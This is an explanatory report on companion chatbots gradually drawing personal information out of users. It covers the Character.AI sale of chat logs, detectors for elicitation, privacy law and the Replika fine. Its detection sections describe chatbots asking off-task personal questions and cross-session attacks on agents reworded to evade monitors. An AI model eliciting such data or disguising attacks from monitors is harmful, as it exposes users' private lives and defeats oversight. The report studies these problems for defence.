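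### From a ten-million-dollar bid to an auction

On 14 November, Character.AI named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, a company registered in Delaware the day before, as the opening bidder for its platform. The bidder offered $10 million and would also take on some debts. The purchase would include the AI models, the app and the accounts with advertising networks, according to *Character.ai users' chats face a $10m sale to Smirks and Pangs* (Rijo, 2026).

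Rijo reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) that the agreement depended on a court order letting the conversations move to the buyer without further consent from users. A chatbot had told users it would seek their permission. Promises about users' privacy would end when the sale closed.

Both the U.S. Trustee and the attorneys general had asked for a *consumer privacy ombudsman*, an independent expert who advises a bankruptcy court on what a sale would mean for customers' data but leaves the decision to the judge. On 30 October Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but didn't require it. By 18 November the U.S. Trustee had appointed Lucy L. Thomson. According to a 30 November statement by North Carolina's attorney general, reported in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), the ombudsman must review any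 proposed sale involving accounts, conversations, sensitive information or AI-related assets.

On 20 November the coalition of attorneys general, which had grown to 42, objected to the sale and asked the judge to exclude certain kinds of sensitive data and the models trained on them. The following week, the judge accepted Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder on condition that Character.AI reveal who was behind it. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) names the backer as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

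Smirks and Pangs won the auction at the beginning of December with a bid worth more than $32 million. The cash part was $24.7 million, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay another $20 million for certain legal claims and a permanent licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property.

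The winning bid works out to about $1.50 for each of the 21 million accounts, but that amount also covers the brand, the app, the models and the conversations of users outside the United States. Nobody has published a separate price for the conversations.

### What the company says

In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says the buyer will keep the platform running and receive user data so that users can still reach their accounts, characters and past conversations. It rejects the description of the deal as "a sale of user data to a data buyer". No accounts of under-18s, or data associated with them, will go to the buyer. The company also says the buyer is committed to maintaining its safety and privacy standards.

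The argument about continuity has some force, because some of Chiu and Foote's participants were very afraid of losing their conversations. A court order to delete everything would protect users who had left but take something valuable from those who had stayed. A court could treat the two groups differently, for example by allowing a conversation to be moved only after its owner had logged in and agreed.

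The buyer needs the conversations to keep the characters running, but could also use them to sell advertising. Whether the stated commitment prevents that depends on the terms of the court's order and the new privacy policy.

The exclusion of minors also covers only users the company knows are minors, and a 14-year-old may have signed up with an adult's date of birth. The sale includes adults' conversations, and parents may have written about their children in them, as the woman on the night shift wrote about her son.

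Character.AI states that it trains its models on users' interactions. Jones argues that deleting a child's conversations therefore wouldn't necessarily remove what the models had learned from them. Models can sometimes reproduce personal information from their training data, but it is unknown how much Character.AI's models could reproduce.

On 5 December 2026, the sale still needed the court's approval. The judge was due to consider it on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month. Users can ask for a copy of their data and delete their accounts before then, as Bradbury notes in *Private chats could be part of this AI company's bankruptcy sale* (2026). People who have forgotten they had an account are unlikely to do so.

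### Why an app asked

None of this evidence shows that an app asked a particular personal question in order to collect the answer. Replika could use its opening survey to adjust the character to the new user, to decide which subscription to offer, or both. Rauh and colleagues left the designer's intention out of their definition of a dark pattern because they could not observe it. In the tracker studies, information reached other companies through standard code that wasn't written for chatbots.

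Trackers are only one way for data to leave a service. An operator could also copy conversations from its own servers to a business partner without anything unusual appearing in the user's browser, so a service that did well in the study by Bekos and colleagues could still be passing on everything.

An auditor could learn a little more by testing whether the answers change how the character treats a user. The auditor could open two new accounts, give opposite answers to a question about mental health, and then hold the same conversations on both. If the character treated both the same way, the app would have collected an answer it didn't use in the chat. The question would then look off-task, though the operator might have asked it for research or safety, or for a feature that it later dropped.

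Better evidence of purpose would come from a company's system prompts, its designers' reasons for adding a question, and the measures its managers used to judge a new version. The Character.AI case has already shown that some useful documents exist. According to the attorneys general's filings, the company told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents and policies applied to that data.

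## Can gradual elicitation be detected across sessions?

Users and outside researchers seldom see a company's system prompts or internal records, so they have to look for gradual elicitation in the conversations. They could measure how much the user has revealed, or how often the chatbot asks for personal information it doesn't need. More software exists for measuring what users reveal, but someone who volunteers everything can reveal the same information as someone a chatbot has questioned for a month, and only the chatbot's messages show the difference.

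Nobody seems to have tested a detector on conversations in which a chatbot questioned real people for weeks. The evidence comes from related problems, such as spotting fraud in a chat or an attack on a company's AI agent.

### Adding up what the user has revealed

Most privacy software checks each message separately, so a bank's customer might reveal a name, a city, an employer and an income over several messages without any one of them triggering an alert. Panjwani (2026), in *CAMP*, proposes software that tracks the details already revealed. It sits between the user and an outside company's model and scores the conversation after every message. When the score reaches a threshold, the software replaces the real details in the conversation history with invented ones before sending the history to the model, then puts the real ones back into the reply.

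The formula is:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{v} w_v \,(1 + a \times \text{links}_v)$$

Here $v$ is a type of information that has appeared in the session, such as a city or a salary. Its weight $w_v$ is at most 1 and is higher for types that do more to identify someone. $\text{links}_v$ is the number of other types that have appeared in the same session, and $a$ sets how much each link adds. The table shows an example with $a = 0.2$, a value chosen for illustration.

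| What the user has revealed | Sum of weights | Links per type | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name (0.6) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 × 1.0 = 0.6 |
| Name and city (0.5) | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 × 1.2 = 1.32 |
| Name, city and employer (0.3) | 1.4 | 2 | 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96 |
| Name, city, employer and salary (0.6) | 2.0 | 3 | 2.0 × 1.6 = 3.2 |

With a threshold of 2, the salary sets off the alarm. With $a = 0.3$, the value used in Panjwani's own tests, the employer would have set it off, since the score would already be 2.24. The weights and $a$ are choices rather than measurements of how easily someone can be identified.

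Every type links to every other, so the links only reflect how many types have come up. A city and an employer get the same score whether they could point to a handful of people in a small town or thousands in a capital. The score also counts each type only once, however many facts of that type come up. Suppose the woman on the night shift revealed her employer (0.3) and, while discussing her budget, her pay (0.6). With Panjwani's setting she would score 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, below even the lowest threshold tested, 1.5. Naming her son's school would add nothing, because it is an organisation like her employer, and the published weights don't cover a child's age or the hours when she is out.

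Panjwani tested the software on four invented conversations of seven to ten turns. With the threshold at 2, it intervened between turn 2 and turn 5. Panjwani reports that no types of real information were exposed to the model, compared with three to six with a standard tool. But the software leaves most messages unaltered until the score reaches the threshold. In the conversation on general topics, the score had passed 1.5 by turn 3 and the software intervened only at turn 5, so the model must already have received some real details.

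The score covers a single session and never falls. If an operator carried it over between sessions, anyone who used a chatbot for a year would probably pass the threshold, whether or not the chatbot had asked for the information. After that, the alarm couldn't show that the chatbot had started asking for more. How fast the score rises would be more informative, especially when compared with how fast it rises for people who use a similar chatbot for similar things.

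Checking sessions one at a time also misses facts that emerge only when someone combines them. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) describes MemJoin, a benchmark in which clues from several invented sessions together reveal a sensitive connection that no single session shows. A detector that looked only for sensitive messages would have nothing to flag in these cases. The researchers tested six memory systems, using the same model to write the answers, and found that connections like these were inferred with all six. MemJoin records separately whether the software stored the clues, whether it retrieved them, and whether the answer stated the connection.

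### How well software spots a disclosure

Counting what a user has revealed requires detecting the disclosures. Zhan and colleagues tested two tools for this. One team member marked the personal information in 60 conversations from their trial, a total of 1,612 turns, and they measured how closely each tool agreed with those marks. They used *Cohen's kappa*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. NuExtract, a language model trained to extract facts from text, scored 0.82. Presidio, an older Microsoft tool that looks for names and for patterns such as phone numbers, scored 0.32.

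CAMP relies on Presidio, with extra patterns for things such as salaries and street addresses. These may help, but Panjwani acknowledges that the software could miss a workplace that someone describes without naming. A language model would probably do better. It would have to run on a computer that the user or operator controls, because sending the conversation to another company to check it for private details would disclose those details. NuExtract can run this way.

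Zhan and colleagues considered NuExtract accurate enough to compare chatbots, but they weren't relying on it for exact totals. Comparing one month with another doesn't require exact totals either. A tool that misses some disclosures can still detect a change if it misses about the same share each month. That share may change if people state facts at first and later only allude to them.

Even a perfect count of disclosures wouldn't show why they increased. In a study by Sumida and colleagues, university students became more comfortable with disclosure over ten sessions with an agent built for friendly conversation, so a rise in someone's openness isn't evidence that a chatbot is collecting information.

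Sumida and colleagues also tried to detect sharp changes in the students' ratings from 351 measures of their words, voices and faces, some of which compared each student with their own usual behaviour. The detector scored 0.197 for sharp rises in comfort with disclosure, on a scale that reflects both missed events and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 0.16. For sharp drops, the detector scored 0.073, slightly below the 0.09 or so expected from guessing. The researchers call the system a proof of concept. A detector that had only the text of a chat would lack the voice and face measures.

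### Counting what the chatbot asks

Counting off-task questions gets closer to elicitation, because it measures what the chatbot does. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (2026) describes a comparable test, which checks whether an agent operating a phone for someone asks for personal data the task doesn't need, gives data to an unnecessary part of an app, or fills in optional fields. Researchers can score these cases because they designed the tasks and know what each requires. In an open conversation, someone has to judge whether each question is off-task.

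Suppose for the moment that a detector can do this perfectly. In an illustration with invented rates, an ordinary chatbot asks an off-task question in 5% of its turns and an eliciting one in 15%. In a session with 20 chatbot turns, this means an average of one question or three. If the alarm goes off at three questions and every turn is independent of the others, the chance that an ordinary chatbot sets it off is:

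$$P(X \ge 3) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{2} \binom{20}{k}\, 0.05^{k}\, 0.95^{20-k} \approx 0.075$$

$X$ is the number of off-task questions in the session. The alarm goes off falsely in 7.5% of sessions with an ordinary chatbot, so someone who used one every day would get about two false alarms a month. For the eliciting chatbot, replacing 0.05 with 0.15 and 0.95 with 0.85 in the formula gives 0.60, so the alarm detects it in only 60% of sessions.

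Over ten sessions, the ordinary chatbot asks an average of 10 questions and the eliciting one an average of 30. An alarm set at 20 questions falsely flags the ordinary chatbot about 0.3% of the time and misses the eliciting one about 1.5% of the time. More turns make detection more reliable because the gap between the two totals grows faster than the random variation around them.

A platform with access to many users' conversations can check for elicitation without waiting for ten sessions. One session from each of 100 users provides 2,000 turns, in which an ordinary chatbot would ask 100 off-task questions on average and an eliciting one would ask 300. An alarm set at 200 such questions would almost never be wrong. This works when a chatbot treats all users alike, as it might if the instruction to ask is in its system prompt. It would not help if an attacker had made the chatbot target one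 particular user.

If eliciting chatbots are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose 100 of a platform's 100,000 chatbots were eliciting personal information. The ten-session alarm would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 270 ordinary chatbots, and someone would have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

### Why the count would be less reliable in practice

Nobody has established the normal rate of off-task questions. The closest evidence is from Zhan and colleagues, who found that in 85% of conversations, their benign chatbots rarely asked for personal data. The rate must also depend on the subject. If an ordinary chatbot's rate rises from 5% to 10% when a user starts to discuss a divorce, the chatbot will set off the ten-session alarm more than half the time. A fairer detector would compare conversations about similar subjects, but it would have fewer turns to count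 for each subject.

Turns aren't independent either, since one question often leads to a follow-up. If off-task questions always came in pairs, the averages in the illustration would stay the same, but false alarms would rise from 0.3% to 2.8% and misses from 1.5% to 5.5%.

People will also disagree about which questions are off-task. Participants in Zhan's trial found the reciprocal chatbots' questions about as relevant as the benign chatbots' questions, and someone labelling the transcripts could easily judge them the same way. If labellers accepted half of an eliciting chatbot's off-task questions as part of the conversation, its apparent off-task rate would fall to 7.5%, and the ten-session alarm would detect it only about 12% of the time.

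An assistant can also elicit information without asking a question. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, the assistant with memory drew out more personal information while asking fewer open questions, because its advice presupposed facts about the user. To catch this, a detector would have to recognise that suggesting cheap supper ideas "for before your shift" assumes the user works shifts. It would then have to check whether the user had mentioned the shifts in the current conversation or the assistant had brought them up from memory.

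### Attacks spread over many sessions

Security researchers face a similar problem with AI agents that do jobs such as customer support or code review. An attacker can spread an attack over many sessions so that each session looks like normal work. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents*, Azarafrooz (2026) built a benchmark, CSTM-Bench, to test whether software can detect such attacks. The detector looks for people misusing an agent rather than a chatbot gradually drawing information out of a person.

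Azarafrooz compared three detectors, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. One judged each session separately, and another read the full log of incoming messages at once. The third read up to 50 messages that software chose because they seemed to fit the agent's job least. For a harder set of tests, a stronger model reworded suspicious sessions to make each one look harmless on its own.

| What the detector read | Attacks caught, easier set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms on harmless sets that resembled attacks |
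|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 7 of 14 |
| A small selection of messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 3 of 14 |

The detector that read one session at a time was bound to do worse on the harder set, because the rewording was designed to get past it. The result for the full-log detector is more surprising, because it read all the sessions together, and on the easier set no log took up more than 15% of the text the model could read at once. Azarafrooz attributes the result to a few telling messages getting lost among many ordinary ones. If so, simply giving a model a year of someone's chats and asking whether anything looks wrong may not work well.

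One scenario came fairly close to gradual elicitation, with harmless questions that added up to sensitive information. The detector with the full log missed it in both sets, while the one with the selected messages caught it in both. But this is one scenario in a benchmark of only 26 attacks and 28 harmless cases, all synthetic. Azarafrooz describes the numbers as directional, since the uncertainty around most of them is larger than the differences between detectors. All three detectors also used only Anthropic models, with prompts that nobody had tried to improve.

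Azarafrooz works for Intrinsec AI, which has published a plugin that overlaps with the method for selecting messages. That is a reason to want an independent replication.

The method may also be hard to transfer to companion apps. It checks messages against a written statement of what the agent is for and what it must never do. A customer-support agent has fairly clear limits, but a companion app is supposed to ask about the user's life, so a question about her son would fit its role.

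### Detectors for fraud in chat

*Social engineering* means manipulating people into giving up information or access. Researchers were building detectors for it in online chat before current chatbots existed. One from 2020, SEADer++, learned from synthetic conversations, and later systems combined several models. *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (Kumarage, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) tested newer detectors on simulated chats. One model played a recruiter, a journalist or someone from a funding agency, and another played the person they contacted. Of the 1,350 conversations, 900 were attempts to obtain personal details, financial information or intellectual property.

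An existing detector, ConvoSentinel, judged 68% of the test conversations correctly, and the researchers' own system judged 81% correctly. But their system was given a description of the target's personality and a list of tactics to look for, which would seldom be available in real use.

Failed attempts were the easiest to detect because the attacker kept repeating obvious requests. The detectors did worse when the attacker had gained the target's trust but hadn't yet obtained anything sensitive. Kumarage and colleagues conclude that existing detectors rely too heavily on sensitive information being disclosed. This is a serious weakness for detecting gradual elicitation, since a single answer about working hours or a child's age hardly looks sensitive. The simulated conversations also lasted only ten turns, so they don't show whether a detector would notice trust building up over weeks.

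A detector also has to act in time to be useful. *Beyond Detection* (Xu, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 300 invented conversations about renting a home, 240 of which were scams. It revealed each conversation a little at a time, and at each step the model could let the conversation continue, recommend checking something, warn the renter or tell them to stop.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3% of the scams, always before the risky request, and in only 1.7% of the legitimate conversations. Qwen2.5-7B never intervened. Llama 3.1 8B intervened more often in legitimate conversations (31.7%) than in scams (24.2%). It also reacted more often when the wording resembled a typical scam, even though the underlying problem was the same.

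These results suggest that a good model can monitor a conversation as it happens. However, the scammers' messages were fixed in advance, so the scammers couldn't adapt to a warning. Every scam in the test also contained one flaw for the model to find and led up to one identifiable request, such as a payment or an upload of documents. Gradual elicitation may not include such a request. If each question about the woman's life is reasonable, Xu and colleagues' test wouldn't help determine which one should trigger a warning.

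Other detectors divide a long deception into stages. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) uses a language model to assign messages to one of seven stages, from the search for an ideal partner to a second fraud against the same victim. The model also considers earlier messages, because a friendly message is hard to interpret without them. The clearest sign is probably a request for money, which comes late. The former fraud workers interviewed by Gressel and colleagues said they collected basic personal facts in the first few conversations, so an alarm at the request for money might protect the victim's savings after those facts had already been disclosed.

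A detector that waits for more evidence is more reliable but raises the alarm later. *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* (2025) deals with this problem in chats where an adult is grooming a child. Earlier detectors were trained on labels for whole conversations, which led them to raise alarms on too little evidence. The paper instead labels the risk at each turn and rewards the detector for balancing speed against accuracy. A detector for gradual elicitation could be trained in a similar way, but people would first have to label thousands of ordinary-looking questions, and they would disagree about some of them.

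### Audits with invented users

An auditor can study an app's questions without reading real people's conversations, by creating accounts for invented people and having software talk to the app. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) did this with Replika in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*. They created nine personas, most with conditions such as depression, anxiety or an eating disorder, and a clinical psychologist helped choose the descriptions. Gemini 2.5 Flash played the personas, and a separate check scored how well each message stayed in character and triggered a new version if necessary.

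Companion apps may treat a new account differently from an established one, so the personas talked with Replika about family, work and hobbies before moving on to sensitive situations. Juneja and Lomidze collected 1,674 exchanges. Software that classifies emotions labelled 39.8% of Replika's replies as mainly curious, more than any other emotion. The researchers suggest that this curiosity draws people into saying more and keeps the conversation going.

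That is at most a hint of elicitation, because a curious reply may ask about exactly what the user wants to discuss, and it may not ask for a personal fact at all. The audit was designed to find harmful replies, such as ones that encouraged disordered eating, so it didn't count requests for personal information.

An audit of gradual elicitation could use the same approach over several weeks. Hwang and colleagues followed their participants for four weeks because earlier research suggested that uneven patterns in a relationship take at least that long to appear. An auditor could have each persona make the same set of requests in the first week and again in the fifth, then compare how many off-task questions and presuppositions the chatbot's replies contained. A second account with memory switched off would help separate the effects of memory from those of an app update, since an update would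 presumably affect both accounts.

A small drift would take a lot of conversation to detect. Suppose the share of turns with an off-task question rises from 5% to 8%. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 1,050 turns from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, even if every turn were independent. That is 53 sessions of 20 turns, more than one user could believably have in a week, but the auditor could use nine personas with six sessions each.

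*Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI systems for mental health support, argues that simulations are much better for finding out what a system would do than what a person would do. An audit with personas can therefore count a chatbot's questions, but the personas' answers are poor evidence of how much real people would reveal. Real conversations collected over months would be better evidence, but the researchers point out that people reveal far more in chat logs than they intend, and that this risk is more common among women and medically underserved communities.

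An audit also covers only the kinds of people the auditor thinks to invent. If an app sought more personal information from users who seemed lonely or well off, an audit using nine personas without those traits would not reveal it. An operator might recognise automated accounts and have the chatbot behave differently with them.

### Who could do the monitoring?

The operator is best placed to detect gradual elicitation, since it can read the system prompt, the stored memories and every user's conversations. But the operator may be the one collecting the information, and a company that profits from knowing its users has little reason to look for evidence that it asks too much. This conflict of interest is smaller when a platform checks chatbots that other people have published on it, although the platform may still earn more from a chatbot that keeps people talking. Zhan and colleagues want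 such platforms to rigorously audit for chatbots designed to extract personal information.

Software on the user's device would be independent of the operator. It could read both sides of the chat and count off-task questions across several chatbots, but it would have access only to that user's conversations. Without the system prompt or the operator's stored notes, it couldn't determine whether a question came from an instruction, an attack or an ordinary assistant's memory. It would be easier to build for a web browser than for a phone, where one app normally can't read what the user types in another.

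There is no standard test of whether such a monitor works. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, finds that privacy research has done more to demonstrate leaks than to enforce limits on what agents may keep and use. It also reports that no benchmark tests an agent against one stated privacy policy in every place where the agent handles data.

A monitor that works across sessions creates its own privacy problem, because it has to keep information from earlier sessions to compare with later ones. Panjwani's software stores the original wording of every personal detail it detects. It deletes the table that matches real details to invented ones when the session ends, but a version that worked across sessions would have to keep much of this information. The detector that did best in CSTM-Bench keeps the messages that stand out most, which in someone's private chats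 might well be the most sensitive ones. Kumarage and colleagues' system needs a profile of the user's personality. A thief might prefer any of these records to the full conversations, because the monitor has already picked out the useful parts.

Counting off-task questions requires much less data. For each session, the monitor could store only the number of chatbot turns and off-task questions, then delete the text. This would be enough for the ten-session alarm in the illustration. But if the alarm went off, nobody could check what the chatbot had asked or whether the questions were justified unless the user or the operator had kept the conversations.

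## What can design and law do to limit it?

Monitoring can show that a chatbot has been asking for more than it needs, but by then the user has already answered. Other measures are meant to reduce what people reveal, or to control what happens to it afterwards. Several depend on the provider's goodwill, so they do little when the provider itself is collecting the information.

### Warnings at the moment of disclosure

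A privacy policy appears when someone signs up, before they have told the chatbot anything. Software could instead warn users when it detects something personal in a message they are about to send. Azam and colleagues think this timing suits companion apps, because the risk changes as conversations become more intimate.

The closest trial comes from social media. In *A Field Trial of Privacy Nudges for Facebook* (2014), Yang Wang and colleagues tested changes to the site with 28 people over six weeks. One change reminded them who would see a post, and another briefly delayed publication so that they could cancel it. The reminders could prevent unintended disclosures without bothering people much. Participants found the delay both useful and annoying.

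Those reminders worked by making people think of an audience. A chatbot user has no visible audience, and a note that a company stores the message is less vivid than imagining a colleague reading it. Warnings about single messages would also have missed most of what the woman on the night shift revealed, because none of her messages looked alarming. A warning based on everything she had said so far would catch more. But once triggered, it might appear in every session, and she would probably learn to click past it. Warnings could also discourage people from describing a symptom or asking for help.

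A provider that wants the information can leave the warning out. A browser extension or the phone's own software can show the warning without relying on the provider.

### Memory that users can inspect and erase

Many assistants let users read and delete their saved memories, but a list of memories doesn't show what someone could infer from them. *Ghost of the Past* (Shuning Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool that infers sensitive facts from a user's past messages, highlights the passages that reveal them and lets the user edit those passages. In a five-day trial with 36 people, the tool improved privacy awareness and protection compared with the default GPT settings, without slowing users down. The trial was too short to show whether people would still be checking after six months.

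A user who erases a chatbot's memory of something may have to explain it again, and with a companion the loss can be personal. One language student in the study by Sumida and colleagues lost interest in the agent after it forgot a cat's name. Azam and colleagues note that leaving a companion app can mean ending something like a relationship while also trying to get sensitive disclosures back. They cite research showing that many online services make deleting an account confusing or laborious. If memories expired unless the user renewed them, erasing them would take less effort, but the chatbot would forget more.

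None of this restrains a provider that is collecting, since it can keep the original conversations after the user has deleted every memory.

### Rewriting messages before they leave the device

Software on the user's own computer can remove personal details before the provider receives them. In *Rescriber* (2025), Jijie Zhou and colleagues tested a browser extension that finds such details in a message and helps the user replace them or make them vaguer. The 12 participants disclosed less unnecessary information and felt that the tool dealt with their privacy concerns. They rated a version that ran on Llama 3 8B, a model small enough to run on the user's own machine, about as highly as one that ran on GPT-4o. They trusted the tool less when it missed details or treated similar ones differently.

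An extension that flags personal details in a user's messages works even if the provider is collecting data, but only for the details it detects and the user agrees to change. Some details can't be removed without making the answer worse. A letter about a rent increase needs the rent, and advice about tenants' rights needs at least the state or country. In the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues, anonymising messages removed most of the coherence that the assistant had gained from memory. The extension also doesn't change what the chatbot asks, so a user who removes her employer's name may type it in two messages later in reply to a question.

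### Keeping the conversation on the device

If the model runs on the user's laptop or phone, the provider doesn't need to receive the conversation. This is the strongest protection against a provider that collects conversations, as long as the app doesn't send the text elsewhere. A user can partly check this by disconnecting from the internet and seeing whether the chatbot still works, although an app could save the text and send it later. Anyone who can unlock the device can still read the record, which may be the greater danger for someone confiding about a partner they live with.

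Models small enough to run on a phone or laptop are weaker than the best commercial ones. *PAPILLON* (Siyan and colleagues, 2024) tried a compromise in which a local model rewrites the request, sends the rewritten version to a stronger model and uses its reply. On a benchmark made from real people's chatbot requests, the best version kept the quality high for 85.5% of requests and leaked 7.5% of the personal details. The researchers didn't test it on people over time.

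A leak of 7.5% is small for one request, but the same facts come up again and again in a long relationship. Suppose each mention of the woman's employer had an independent 7.5% chance of getting through. After ten mentions, the chance that the provider had received it at least once would be:

$$1 - (1 - 0.075)^{10} \approx 0.54$$

The mentions wouldn't really be independent, because software that recognises a name once will probably recognise it again. A list of details to remove would help, but the list itself would be sensitive.

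### Limits on unprompted personal questions

An operator could instruct its chatbot to ask only for what the current request needs, or to give a reason before asking for anything else. The instruction would also have to cover remarks that presuppose a fact, such as the one in the simulation by Kaneko and colleagues.

Nobody seems to have tested such a limit on real users over several weeks. In the short trial by Zhan and colleagues, the benign chatbots rarely asked for personal data and obtained almost none, which suggests a limit would work, at least in casual conversation.

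A strict limit would make some chatbots worse and a few dangerous. When someone asks about a painkiller, a chatbot should ask what other medicines they take, even if they didn't bring the subject up. A companion chatbot that never asked about a user's day would be poor company, and many users would leave for one that did. Operators therefore have a commercial reason to avoid the limit, and an operator that wants users' personal information won't adopt it at all. Platforms that host other people's chatbots could still impose it.

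### What the GDPR requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers companies that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the companies are based. Its rule of *data minimisation* allows a company to collect, use and keep only the personal data that its purpose requires. For example, a chatbot writing to a user's landlord needs the amount of the rent but not the name of a child's school.

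*Purpose limitation* means that the company must collect data for a specific purpose and can't later use it for an incompatible one. If the woman told the chatbot her rent to get help with a letter, the company would need a separate justification to use that figure to select loan advertisements. Both rules depend on how broadly the company may describe its purpose. If the purpose is to be a friend who knows the user, almost any fact looks necessary. European regulators said in 2013 that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague. In 2024, in a case that Max Schrems brought against Meta, the EU's Court of Justice held that a social network can't target advertising using all the personal data it has gathered, without limits on time or type of data.

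Stricter rules apply to *special-category data*, which include facts about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and ethnic origin. A company may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent for a specified purpose. The Court of Justice held in 2022 that the category includes data that reveal such facts indirectly, such as a spouse's name, which can reveal someone's sexual orientation.

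The GDPR has no general exemption for facts that people volunteer. Luka, the American company that makes Replika, argued for something close to one in a letter to Italy's data protection regulator, the Garante. It said that users share sensitive facts spontaneously and that this counts as explicit consent, according to the Garante's decision on Replika, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

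Suppose a companion chatbot says it has been feeling low and asks whether the user ever does, and she replies that she takes antidepressants. Her answer is hardly spontaneous, and even if she had raised the subject herself, she would have chosen only to tell the character, without agreeing that the company could keep the fact for two years or use it to train a model. Luka's argument is stronger for processing her message to write a reply, because she plainly wants one and the software can't write it otherwise.

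The Garante's emergency order of February 2023 listed the article on special-category data among the possible violations. The formal charges a year later omitted that article, and the published decision makes no finding on Luka's argument.

### The Replika fine

The case began on 2 February 2023, when the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and Luka blocked the app there. In June the regulator agreed to suspend the order if Luka made changes, including a new privacy policy and a check on users' ages. It brought formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not reply to them or ask for a hearing.

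The decision of 10 April 2025 judges Replika as it was on the day of the emergency order, and finds violations on these grounds:

- **Legal basis.** Luka had not identified which of the GDPR's legal grounds, such as consent or a contract, justified each use of people's data. Its privacy policy gave no ground at all for using data to develop the model.
- **Transparency.** The policy was available only in English, gave no storage period and was misleading about whether data went to the United States. It also failed to make clear that the app was only for adults.
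- **Age checks.** Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender, but not an age. It didn't block people who said they were children, and its replies to them could be sexually explicit.

The Garante rejected a further charge about children's consent, because Replika was not offered to children. The published text omits the passages on the penalty, but the Garante's press release *AI* gives the fine as €5 million. Luka also had 30 days to correct the remaining faults. Users could still register with an adult's date of birth and then change it to a child's in their profile without losing access, and the policy still did not say how long data would be stored.

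The decision found a breach of data minimisation only because Luka had processed the data of children whom its own rules excluded, and so had more data than an adult service required. The Garante didn't consider whether Replika asked adults for too much data. When Rauh and colleagues later audited the app, it still opened with its survey about desires and mental health.

Notes on both the decision and the press release say an appeal is pending, and there appears to be no published ruling on it. The Garante has also opened a separate investigation into whether Luka had valid legal grounds for training and running the model. That could matter more for elicitation, since Luka says it improves the model with snippets of conversation after removing names, addresses and similar identifiers, a process that would leave in details such as night shifts and a seven-year-old.

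On 18 March 2026 Rome's civil court annulled another of the regulator's fines, a €15 million penalty on OpenAI, because the wrong regulator had imposed it (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for data processing that crosses borders. OpenAI's Irish company qualified as such an establishment in February 2024, during the Italian case, and the court held that the case should then have moved to Ireland. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an analysis on the European Law Blog, finds this reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement around the launch of new products.

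Luka claimed early on to have staff in the Netherlands who took part in decisions about data, but it gave no company name or address there, and the Garante dismissed the claim. The OpenAI ruling would help Luka only if the company could prove it had such an establishment before the decision.

Regulators can get companies to change their products even without a fine that holds up on appeal. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that OpenAI added a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023. Replika's developer also made most of its changes under the emergency order, two years before the fine.

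### The EU ban on manipulative techniques

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The fine can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. To prove a violation, a regulator must show that the technique appreciably impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, that the person made a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that this caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

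This description fits a fraudster's chatbot that promises confidentiality and then helps to empty someone's savings account, but it fits the slow collection of ordinary facts badly. The woman might have named her employer anyway, and nobody can rerun her conversation to find out. A regulator could instead test the product by randomly giving some people a version without the suspected instruction, much as Zhan and colleagues compared their chatbots. That would show the instruction's average effect, but not whether it led her to name her employer.

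Harm is even harder to prove. The Act's preamble emphasises serious effects on health or finances, and telling a chatbot the name of a child's school has no such effect by itself. Any damage would come later, perhaps if someone stole or bought the data. The preamble does mention harms that build up over time, in a passage on exploiting vulnerable people, which the Act bans separately.

The ban can apply even if the company intended no harm and its technique distorted people's behaviour without being meant to. But a manipulative technique must still be "purposefully" manipulative, so an assistant that draws out facts only because it has a memory probably falls outside the ban.

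### The FTC inquiry

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI to answer questions about chatbots that act as companions. Lennett (2025), in *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*, explains that the agency used a power meant for broad studies, which doesn't require a particular enforcement case. The companies had 45 days to respond, according to PPC Land's *FTC orders seven AI chatbot companies to detail child safety measures*, and the inquiry covers advertising and data handling as well as safety. It could therefore reveal what companies do with personal information from conversations, which outside audits can't establish.

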